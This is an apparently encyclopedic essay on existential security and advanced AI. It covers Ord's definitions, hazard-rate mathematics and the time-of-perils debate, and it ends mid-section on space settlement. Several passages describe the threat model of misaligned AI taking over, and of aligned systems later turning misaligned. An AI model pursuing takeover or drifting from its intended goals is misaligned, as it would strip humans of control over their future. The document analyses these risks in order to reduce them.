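# Existential security after advanced AI: what a lasting state of safety would require and how to reach it

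## What existential security means

Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. The term belongs to the study of existential risk, a small academic field that took shape in the early twenty-first century, though philosophers had debated much the same questions about nuclear war during the Cold War. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the term its usual meaning in *The Precipice* (2020). Artificial intelligence (AI) has since become central to the subject for two opposite reasons. According to *AI Tools for Existential Security*, an essay from the research group Forethought, rapid AI progress is the greatest present source of existential risk, but with careful handling it could also equip people to deal with that risk.

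### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, Ord describes the set of all futures that human choices could still bring about. Humanity's potential is the value of the best futures in that set that people could realistically reach. An existential catastrophe permanently shrinks the set, putting almost all of that value out of reach.

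Ord distinguishes three ways for this to happen. Extinction leaves only the one future that unfolds without human choices. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues in a terrible form that nobody can change. Ord's example is a global totalitarian regime that can stay in power indefinitely. All three are what the field calls lock-in, where some feature of the world becomes so fixed that later people cannot undo it.

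The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to whether an event is an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but it does not qualify because civilisation did not collapse. Ord allows that an existential catastrophe could also occur without hurting anybody alive at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point more formally by describing the state of the world with three separate coordinates, for biological survival, civilisation and human agency, which need not share a scale. The paper also warns that no description of a state can establish, on its own, that the state is irreversible. This matters little for extinction but a good deal for dystopia, because the claim that a tyranny will last forever is a forecast, and nobody can infer it from the tyranny's present strength.

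The word "humanity" is a further complication, because Ord does not mean only *Homo sapiens* and sometimes writes of humanity or its rightful heirs. Digital beings would count as heirs if they could fulfil the potential that humans have. Successors whose existence had very little value would not count, and being replaced by them would be a catastrophe. Whether a future with capable machines and no humans is a catastrophe therefore depends on whether the machines' lives have value, which is partly a moral question. How bad a society must be to count as a dystopia is also partly a moral question, so people who agree on every fact about a future may still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

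### Ord's two tasks and three phases

Ord divides the work of reaching existential security into two tasks. The first is to *preserve* humanity's potential by getting out of immediate danger, through direct work on the most pressing risks and whatever changes to norms and institutions can come quickly. The second is to *protect* that potential by building lasting safeguards. Ord compares the first task to putting out a fire and the second to making changes so that fire is never again a serious threat. For example, persuading a laboratory to abandon a dangerous experiment helps preserve humanity's potential, while an institution that could reliably spot such experiments two centuries from now would help protect it.

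Nobody could write a complete list of future dangers, but protection does not require one. For Ord, it is enough that humanity takes new risks seriously from their onset and then either manages or avoids them. The total risk over humanity's whole future must be small, and even a risk that looks modest in any one century can add up to near-certain ruin over enough centuries. The total need not be zero, however. Ord does at one point sum up the aim as making it impossible to fail, but this is a slogan, and elsewhere Ord calls zero risk an impossible target whose pursuit could well backfire.

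The two tasks can go on in parallel, and together they make up the first phase of what Ord calls a grand strategy for humanity. The second phase is the long reflection, a safe period in which people work out what kind of future they want before they do anything irreversible. In the third phase, they try to achieve that future. Ord puts safety first because, unlike reflection, it can't be delayed.

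The philosopher William MacAskill described the long reflection to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Humanity first reduces existential risk to "basically zero" and gains far more intelligence and knowledge than it has now. Then perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, without yet settling the stars or committing civilisation to any one plan. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is the same share of its life as about seven hours in a life of eighty years. The argument for the long reflection is that people today are probably making moral mistakes as serious as that of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. They would do well to find these mistakes before making anything permanent. MacAskill also hopes that people with very different values could agree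 on this as a common goal, though critics doubt that anyone could sustain such a period.

In another 2018 interview, MacAskill used the phrase "existential security" for the position humanity would reach by cutting extinction risks to nearly nothing. Taken literally, this sense is narrower than Ord's because it leaves out collapse and dystopia, and it also requires a lower level of risk.

### A different use of the term

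In international relations, "existential security" has a different meaning. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed it as a framework for security policy, meaning an account of what policy should protect and from what. Sears considered the existing frameworks, national security and human security, inadequate for threats to the whole species, and thought the national security framework could make such threats worse. The alternative would protect humankind from dangers of human origin, ranging from the collapse of civilisation to extinction.

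Sears uses "existential security" to mean a way of making policy, whereas Ord uses it to mean a condition of the world. Every government could adopt Sears's framework and the world might still be extremely dangerous. The two concepts also cover different dangers. Sears's framework excludes asteroids, and it does not obviously include a stable global tyranny.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a concern close to that last gap. They point out that calling something a threat to survival has historically served to justify exceptional measures. Emergency measures against risks have no obvious stopping point, because risks may be distant and uncertain, whereas threats are at least direct and looming. Someone also has to decide what "humanity" needs, and in practice that may be a global security elite acting in its own interests. Ord's definition partly answers this objection,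 because it counts a permanent world tyranny as a failure rather than an acceptable way to achieve safety. But an unjust world order that later generations could still overthrow is not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, so Hobson and Corry's objection still applies to it.

### Advanced AI and three dangers

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, popularised the term. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most people underestimate how large a change the term requires. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the scientific revolution or the two world wars.

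*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this term, which refers to capabilities, from "transformative AI", which refers to effects. AI can fit one term without fitting the other. A great many AI systems, each no better than a good human scientist, might transform the world economy, while a superintelligence that its makers never used would have no such effect.

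Three dangers from such systems bear on existential security. One is takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Ord gave the basic argument in conversation with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humans, and not orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work together. A system that surpassed humans in these abilities would remove the advantage that put them in charge. Whether that ends badly depends on the system's goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would end in unprecedented catastrophe.

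States could go to war over AI even if no AI system is misaligned. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI developments could upset the balance of power and make conflict between great powers more likely. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to strike before that happens.

The remaining danger is that a few people seize power with the help of AI that obeys them perfectly. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A ruler with capable and obedient machines would depend on them much less. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, lists global tyranny under a single unconstrained actor alongside loss of control and war between AI superpowers. It also lists the gradual displacement of humans from decision-making, which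 could presumably have much the same result as an AI takeover even if no AI system rebelled.

These dangers correspond roughly to Ord's three catastrophes, with takeover leading to extinction, war to collapse and a seizure of power to dystopia. More importantly, a remedy for one danger can make another worse. For example, an authority strong enough to prevent any war over AI would also be a tempting target for a seizure of power.

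Expectations about timing have changed greatly in ten years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, which Muehlhauser called very contentious. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reported that by September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was warning that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important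 Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. These are personal judgements, and Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress others. But Amodei was also calling on companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI. The nature of a secure end state has become a practical question because slowing down gives people more time, and whoever designs such a scheme has to know what that time is for.

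### Three targets that are easy to confuse

People who want AI to "go well" may have quite different goals. The least demanding is for advanced AI to arrive without an existential catastrophe. Ord's 2020 estimate of AI risk was about this goal. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 50 per cent chance of something more intelligent than humanity appearing within a hundred years and, if it did, an 80 per cent chance that humanity would survive and stay in charge of its future. The risk was therefore 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent.

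Lasting security from AI is a more demanding target. Katzke and Bullock, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, use "existential security" to mean a state in which existential risk *from AI* has become negligible, either forever or at least for as long as people need to plan the future carefully. They add that this state should keep humanity's options open and should not lock in even a mediocre future. A permanent halt to AI development would meet this target without humanity ever passing through the transition.

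Existential security in Ord's sense is the most demanding, because it covers every source of risk. Ord estimates total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, and the part due to AI at one in ten. If the risks are independent, removing AI risk leaves 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or roughly 7 per cent. Engineered pandemics, at one in thirty, are a large part of that remainder. Independence is doubtful, since AI may help people make pathogens or stop them. Katzke and Bullock accept that reducing AI risk is an imperfect proxy for reducing existential risk in general, so if two plans were equally good on AI risk, they would prefer the one that let humanity use advanced AI sooner against nuclear, biological and climate risks.

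A world could survive the transition to advanced AI and still lack existential security. Suppose two rival powers build superintelligence within a year of each other. The systems do what their governments ask, nobody stages a coup and no war breaks out. Thirty years later, most people would say humanity had come through the transition safely. But each power has aimed new AI-designed weapons at the other, and only the fear of retaliation keeps the peace. Convergence Analysis argues that nuclear deterrence does not amount to existential security because it works only to the extent that nuclear powers act rationally, and the same objection applies here.

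The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows that such a peace can depend on luck. American ships were dropping practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Savitsky, thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to fire the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine in the flotilla, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one and talked Savitsky down. Ord, who tells the story in the Future of Life Institute interview, concedes that Savitsky might have backed down anyway, and guesses that humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war. Weapons designed by a superintelligence might be harder to survive, and the two powers would have to get through every such crisis for as long as their standoff lasted.

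Suppose the two powers sign a treaty that permanently ends the standoff and removes the danger from AI, but any competent laboratory can still make a pathogen that could kill everyone. That world would be secure from AI but would still lack existential security.

Security from AI and existential security differ in duration as well as breadth. Katzke and Bullock give several hundred or several thousand years as an example of the expected time to failure they want, while Ord's target covers humanity's whole future. Several hundred years would be an enormous improvement on the present and would leave plenty of time for planning. But a world with an expected lifetime of a thousand years would probably not last long enough to complete MacAskill's ten-thousand-year reflection.

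## How low the risk must be, and for how long

A civilisation's chance of lasting ten thousand years, or a billion, depends on its *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened earlier. For example, a hazard rate of 1 per cent for the thirtieth century means that a civilisation still intact at the start of 2901 has a 1 per cent chance of suffering a catastrophe by the end of 3000.

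If r₁ is the hazard rate in the first century, r₂ the rate in the second, and so on, then a civilisation's chance of surviving n centuries is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ), because it must get through each century in turn. With risks of 1 per cent and then 2 per cent, this comes to 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 per cent. Adding the risks gives nearly the same answer, but only when their total is small. For example, a risk of 1 per cent in each of a hundred centuries adds up to 100 per cent, but the chance of surviving them all is about 37 per cent.

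### Why a constant risk is fatal in the end

If the hazard rate is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small r is. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a risk of 0.001 per cent per thousand years. A billion years contain a million such periods, so the chance of surviving them all is about 0.0045 per cent.

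In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the example of a risk that stays at 1 per cent per century. If the risk per century is a constant r, the average time to catastrophe is 1/r centuries, so humanity could expect to last another 100 centuries, only a twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* points out that the expected remaining lifetime under a constant hazard rate never changes, so a civilisation that had survived 5,000 centuries at this rate could still expect another 100.

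The value of one safe century is therefore easy to overrate. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) criticises calculations that focus on cumulative risk, the total over a long future, when the action being assessed changes the risk in only one period. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, removing this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected future.

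### The finite-sum condition

The probability of surviving forever is above zero only if the risks of all the centuries add up to a finite number. If a century's risk is r, the chance of surviving it is 1 − r, which is never greater than e⁻ʳ. The chance of surviving every century is therefore at most e raised to the power of minus the sum of the risks, which falls to zero if that sum grows without limit. A finite sum is also enough, provided no single century is certain to be fatal. In that case, the risks from some century onwards add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving all of those centuries is better than one half. Only a finite number of centuries come before that point, so the chance of surviving them is also positive.

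Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the same condition for continuous time. They plot the hazard rate against time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk. Survival is possible only if that area is finite. A civilisation therefore can't make itself permanently safe by freezing its technology at a level that still carries some risk, because its hazard rate would stay above zero for ever.

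Ord's second example meets the condition. The risk again starts at 1 per cent, but it falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on. These risks add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 10 per cent, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 90.46 per cent. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, expresses such totals as the length of time at the initial risk that would give the same chance of survival. On this measure, Ord's unending future carries the same total risk as just under ten centuries at 1 per cent.

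A civilisation that followed Ord's series would eventually have to protect itself against asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as its own inventions. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord puts the risk from natural catastrophes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the total risk in his series has to be lower than that by the forty-fifth century.

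Eubanks also shows how modest, steady effort could satisfy the condition. Suppose someone keeps data on a hard drive that has an even chance of failing each year. The owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail. The chance that every drive fails in the same year is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, so the sum is finite and the data has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But this assumes the drives fail independently. If there is a constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives at once, the chance of the data lasting for ever is zero. By the same reasoning, settlements on other planets would not protect humanity from a danger that could reach all of them.

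### When the future is finite

Even if the risk per century keeps falling, the total over all centuries may not be finite. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first century, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on. These risks add up without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Yet the chance of surviving a million centuries is still about 87 per cent, and it takes more than 10²⁹ centuries to fall to a half. Whether catastrophe is certain over unlimited time may therefore matter very little over any period that physics allows.

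A constant existential risk is tolerable if it is low enough and the future is finite. Suppose that humanity's future will end in any case when the last stars die, a trillion years from now, and that existential risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion per year until then. The total risk over the whole period is only about 1 per cent, so existential security does not strictly require the annual risk to keep falling. But a constant risk has to be extraordinarily low to keep the total this small. The rate in this example is a hundred million times lower than Ord's estimate of natural risk.

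The table gives the highest constant risk that leaves a 90 per cent chance of surviving for different lengths of time, and the average time to catastrophe at that rate.

| Length of future | Highest constant risk per century | Expected time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 950 | 95,000 years |
| 1 million years | 1 in 95,000 | 9.5 million years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 95 million | 9.5 billion years |
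| 1 trillion years | 1 in 95 billion | 9.5 trillion years |

In every row, the expected time to failure is about nine and a half times the period that civilisation has to get through.

### An expected time to failure of a thousand years

Convergence Analysis sets the bar for AI risk at an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years, which is less demanding than it sounds. If the hazard rate is constant, an average of 1,000 years means a risk of about 9.5 per cent per century, more than nine times the starting figure in Ord's series. About half of all such worlds would fail within 700 years.

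The Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, uses the same rate, 0.1 per cent per year, to allow for the possibility of human extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at this rate, extinction within 5,000 years is 99.3 per cent likely, and the chance of surviving for 10,000 years, the length of MacAskill's long reflection, is less than 1 in 22,000.

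Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the coming century, if spread evenly over time, corresponds to an expected time to failure of about 950 years. Even a world in which AI stayed permanently as dangerous as Ord thinks it is now would therefore pass a test of "several hundred years". This is hard to reconcile with Convergence Analysis's own principle that any non-negligible existential risk is unsustainable.

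The bar is more reasonable for a waystation, a temporary condition in which people prepare for something better. Fifty years at this rate would carry about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which might be worth accepting for that much time to work on making AI safe. Convergence Analysis allows for temporary end states, but then the plan has to include a way out, and the relevant risk is the total over the whole intended stay.

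The expected time to failure can also be long even when early collapse is likely. A scheme with a 90 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years and a 10 per cent chance of lasting for 10,000 has an expected time to failure of about 1,000 years, but hardly anyone would call it safe. A scheme with a 1 per cent chance of lasting for ever has an infinite expected time to failure, even if it is otherwise certain to collapse next week. The probability of surviving a stated period is a better criterion because a small chance of lasting very long can raise it only slightly.

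### Transition risk and state risk

Much of the danger from AI may come from building it for the first time, so Ord's 10 per cent is not really a steady rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes *state risk*, the risk of being in a certain state, from *transition risk* (or step risk), the risk of moving to a new one. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, state risk accumulates with time spent in the state, as the danger from asteroids does, whereas transition risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The page lists AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

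A transition with risk q multiplies the chance of survival by (1 − q) once. If humanity had a 10 per cent chance of ruin in the transition to advanced AI and then followed Ord's declining series, its chance of lasting for ever would be 0.9 × 0.9046, or about 81 per cent. Humanity could therefore have a long future even after a very dangerous transition, but not if it faced a far smaller risk every century for ever.

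The distinction also affects timing. People have reason to reduce a state risk as early as they can, but postponing a transition adds risk only through the other dangers they face while they wait. Suppose these other risks total 7 per cent per century, accrue steadily, and would end with a safe transition. Waiting ten years then adds a risk of about 0.7 per cent. If the transition now carries a 10 per cent risk, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to below about 9.3 per cent.

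All this assumes that the transition happens once and leaves no danger behind, but neither is guaranteed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which developing dangerous technologies is like playing Russian roulette repeatedly. If the transitions never end, their risks have to meet the finite-sum condition, just as the risks from an endless series of centuries do. *The discount rate is not zero* uses the term "lingering risk" for danger that remains after a transition. AI systems might be aligned at first and become misaligned later, or somebody might steal or manipulate them, so protection against bad AI would have to continue indefinitely. One commenter on that essay thought that attacks by misaligned systems on a world defended by aligned ones could pose a risk of 1 to 5 per cent per century. If so, even a successful transition would leave the world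 with an expected lifetime of only about 2,000 to 10,000 years.

### Two possible worlds

The discussion so far has treated the hazard rate as known, but nobody knows what it will be. *The discount rate is not zero* uses a single best guess, in which the risk levels off at 1 in 10,000 per year after two centuries. It calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years.

Carl Shulman replied that a conclusion like this depends on being more than 99 per cent sure that civilisation will never reach a safe and stable state. Suppose, for example, that there is an even chance that the future is safe, with no existential risk, and an even chance that it is unsafe, with a risk of 10 per cent per century. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 67 per cent after ten centuries and barely above 50 per cent after a hundred. It hardly falls after that, because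 the unsafe future contributes almost nothing to the chance of surviving so long. Averaging the two rates and applying 5 per cent per century throughout would instead give a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries.

Shulman takes the reasoning from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate determines how much to discount the distant future. This reasoning greatly weakens the case for assuming a short future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance, a subjective guess, that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even 5 per cent is more than a thousand times the chance of lasting 10,000 years at Stern's rate.

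The result depends on a real chance of reaching a very safe world. If the possible rates are spread smoothly, with none of the probability concentrated at or near zero, the chance of survival does not level off. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a result by Sozou in which the chance of survival declines as 1/(1 + kt), where t is time and k is a constant. With an average rate of 5 per cent per century, this gives 17 per cent after a hundred centuries and 2 per cent after a thousand. These chances are far higher than they would be with a known rate of 5 per cent, but they still tend to zero. Long-run survival therefore depends on how likely humanity is to reach a world whose total risk is small, which depends largely on whether hazard rates fall.

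### Why a good record proves little

Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is a poor way to find out which world one is in. In the example above, fifty years without a catastrophe would raise the probability of the safe world only from 50 per cent to just over 51, because even the unsafe world has a 95 per cent chance of lasting that long.

The best record available is our species' own survival. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A species would have less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years at the higher rate, and about one in ten at the lower. Two thousand centuries of survival therefore show only that the risk from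 natural causes is probably below about 0.1 per cent per century. They can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers that did not exist for most of that time.

By the same standard, it would take about 23,000 years without a catastrophe to show that a new world order had reached even Ord's starting figure of 1 per cent per century. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100 trillion per year would take 230 trillion years, far longer than the trillion-year future that rate is meant to protect. These figures also assume that conditions stay the same throughout. If each generation of AI systems replaces the last within a few years, one generation's record of avoiding catastrophe is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

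Engineers met this problem long ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Ladkin (2005) describes a "hard mathematical limit" on what testing can establish about complex software, which Littlewood and Strigini and Butler and Finelli published independently in 1993. Better testing methods do not remove this limit. Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate that it meets ultra-high dependability requirements.

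Rushby (2014) starts instead from how confident assessors can be that the software contains no faults. A program with no faults never fails, however long it runs, so if assessors are justifiably 90 per cent confident that it has none, the chance that it will never fail is at least 90 per cent. This is the same calculation as the earlier one with two worlds. Applying this approach to civilisation would require evidence about why catastrophe cannot happen, such as evidence that nobody is able to build the weapon that would cause it.

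Such reasoning can be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the figure is the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose an argument puts existential risk at one in a trillion per century, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed and the true risk is 1 per cent per century. The risk over the next century is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred million times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. The chance of surviving for a billion years is still close to 99 per cent, because there is a 99 per cent chance that the argument is sound.

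## Whether risk can be expected to fall

According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level within a few centuries if humanity survives until then. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) imagined intelligent life on many worlds discovering science and almost at once gaining the power to destroy itself. In his account, some civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Ord takes up the idea in *The Precipice* and agrees with Sagan that the underlying problem is a lack of wisdom rather than an excess of technology.

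The hypothesis that risk will fall needs an argument, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* (2023). People who think risk is high now usually blame new technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

### What depends on the hypothesis

Thorstad's model shows how much is at stake. Suppose that each century of human existence has value v, that the risk is r in each of the next N centuries, and that it is rₗ in every century after that. The expected value of the future is then

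[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

The value of a world that stays dangerous forever is v(1 − r)/r, and the value of a world that has become safe is v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ. The formula is a weighted average of the two, where the weight on the safe world is the chance of surviving the perilous period, (1 − r)ᴺ.

If r is 20 per cent and rₗ is 0.1 per cent, the dangerous world is worth four centuries and the safe one is worth 999. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of reaching safety, and the future is worth about 641 centuries. If it lasts twenty, the chance falls to about 1 per cent and the future is worth about 15 centuries.

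In the same model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth the sum of two terms. The first, f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ], never exceeds the value of one century. The second is f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ times the value of the safe world. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, alongside the chance of surviving the perilous period.

| Perilous centuries | Chance of surviving them | Value if later risk is 1% | If 0.1% | If 0.01% |
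|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

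In this model, higher risk makes risk reduction more valuable only when the perilous period is short, although many people assume it always does. The value of reducing risk depends mainly on r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, where r is the risk per century during the period and N is the period's length in centuries. This quantity rises with r only while r is below 1/N. If the period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much when r is 20 per cent as when it is 2 per cent. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth little more than a quarter as much at 20 per cent as at 2 per cent, because a civilisation facing such high risk will probably perish later anyway.

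Unless risk falls, other changes to the model do not justify the usual assumption. If value grows with the square of time, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is a constant 20 per cent per century, but nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2 per cent. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends this family of models to include actions that may have lasting effects. But Thorstad calculates that with a constant risk of 20 per cent and no growth in value, even a 90 per cent cut in every future century's risk would be worth only 45 centuries.

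Thorstad concludes that anyone who thinks both that risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value must rely on the hypothesis that a short time of perils will be followed by very low risk. They do not need to be sure of it, because even a 10 per cent chance of the most favourable case in the table contributes 16 centuries. Thorstad would therefore have to show that the hypothesis is very unlikely, not just unproven.

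Existential security is more demanding than the model's safe world, where a constant risk still leads to catastrophe eventually.

### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will acquire the wisdom to handle its new powers. Ord treats humanity as a single agent, still very young, that could develop virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals did not change much. Thorstad replies that neither author explains why humanity should become wiser soon or why this should reduce risk so steeply. The values in the table become large only if later risk is hundreds of times lower than present risk.

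A government that cares only about its own citizens undervalues the survival of everyone else. Unity would correct this, but if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people merged with all the others, it would have only twenty times as many people to care about. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to such a country. For China or India, which each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, the figure would be less than seven. These figures probably understate the benefit, because unity would also remove the reason that rival states have to build dangerous weapons. The appeal to patience is harder to defend, because although some countries have created assemblies or commissioners to speak for future generations, voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

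### Richer societies and safety

One economic argument holds that growing wealth could reduce risk even if people become no wiser. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Some economists think this makes pollution rise and then fall as countries develop, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020, and Thorstad considers the result one of the best arguments for a time of perils.

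Thorstad objected that risk in Aschenbrenner's model came from consumption. That suits climate change, but the dangers that most worry pessimists, AI and engineered pathogens, grow with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a model in which technology itself is dangerous. Its hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

where A is the level of technology, δ̄ is a constant and x is the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. When x is 1, society makes no sacrifices for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Society can lower x by banning a risky process, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection.

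The model assumes that β is greater than α, so the hazard rate falls if people hold their consumption steady and devote all the gains from new technology to safety. If β were not greater than α, catastrophe would eventually occur unless consumption fell to zero. The assumption may fail for some dangers. Thorstad gives the example of asteroids, where full protection would require a way to deflect them. Ord and others think developing one would be a bad idea, because the technology would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

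The outcome also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of a little extra consumption. If γ is 1.5, doubling it reduces that value by about 65 per cent. An ideal planner at first accepts rising risk for more consumption, and later gives up more and more consumption for safety. From then on, the gain from a small percentage rise in consumption has to equal the harm from the extra risk. That harm is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilisation's future.

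If γ is above 1, that gain shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and total risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in inverse proportion to time, and total risk is infinite. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a level above zero. The planner does not need to care much about the distant future, since the result holds for any positive discount rate that allows an optimal policy to exist.

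Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5 and a starting date of 1949. The hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year at present and peaks around 2049. The chance of surviving for ever from now on is about 65 per cent. They chose some of the numbers to make a clear graph, so none of this is a forecast, but it shows how much consumption people might give up for safety. In the long run technology grows by 2 per cent a year and consumption by only 0.8 per cent, so the share of potential consumption that people enjoy halves about every 58 years. The hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve.

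Real governments may not make this sacrifice. Every country benefits from safety, so each has a reason to rely on others to provide it, and Thorstad adds that short election cycles and cognitive biases discourage spending on the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and policy lowers x on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. The hazard rate summed over all time is finite if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but infinite if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, which makes catastrophe certain.

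Carl Shulman raises a more basic objection in a forum discussion of the 2020 model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. However rich a state is, it may spend money on war and on technologies that could cause a global catastrophe if it fears conquest. The planner in the model has no rivals, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons for building dangerous AI quickly. Competition may prevent spending on safety even when wealth makes it more affordable.

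However, slower growth can increase risk. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. If risky technology already exists, stagnation prolongs the danger and delays both technical solutions and the wealth needed to pay for safety.

### Settling other worlds

Sagan thought that every civilisation must travel into space to survive. The astronomer Ćirković goes further and argues that colonising space is humanity's only viable prospect of long-term survival. If people lived on several planets, a catastrophe on one would spare the others, and only an unlikely run of separate disasters would destroy them all.

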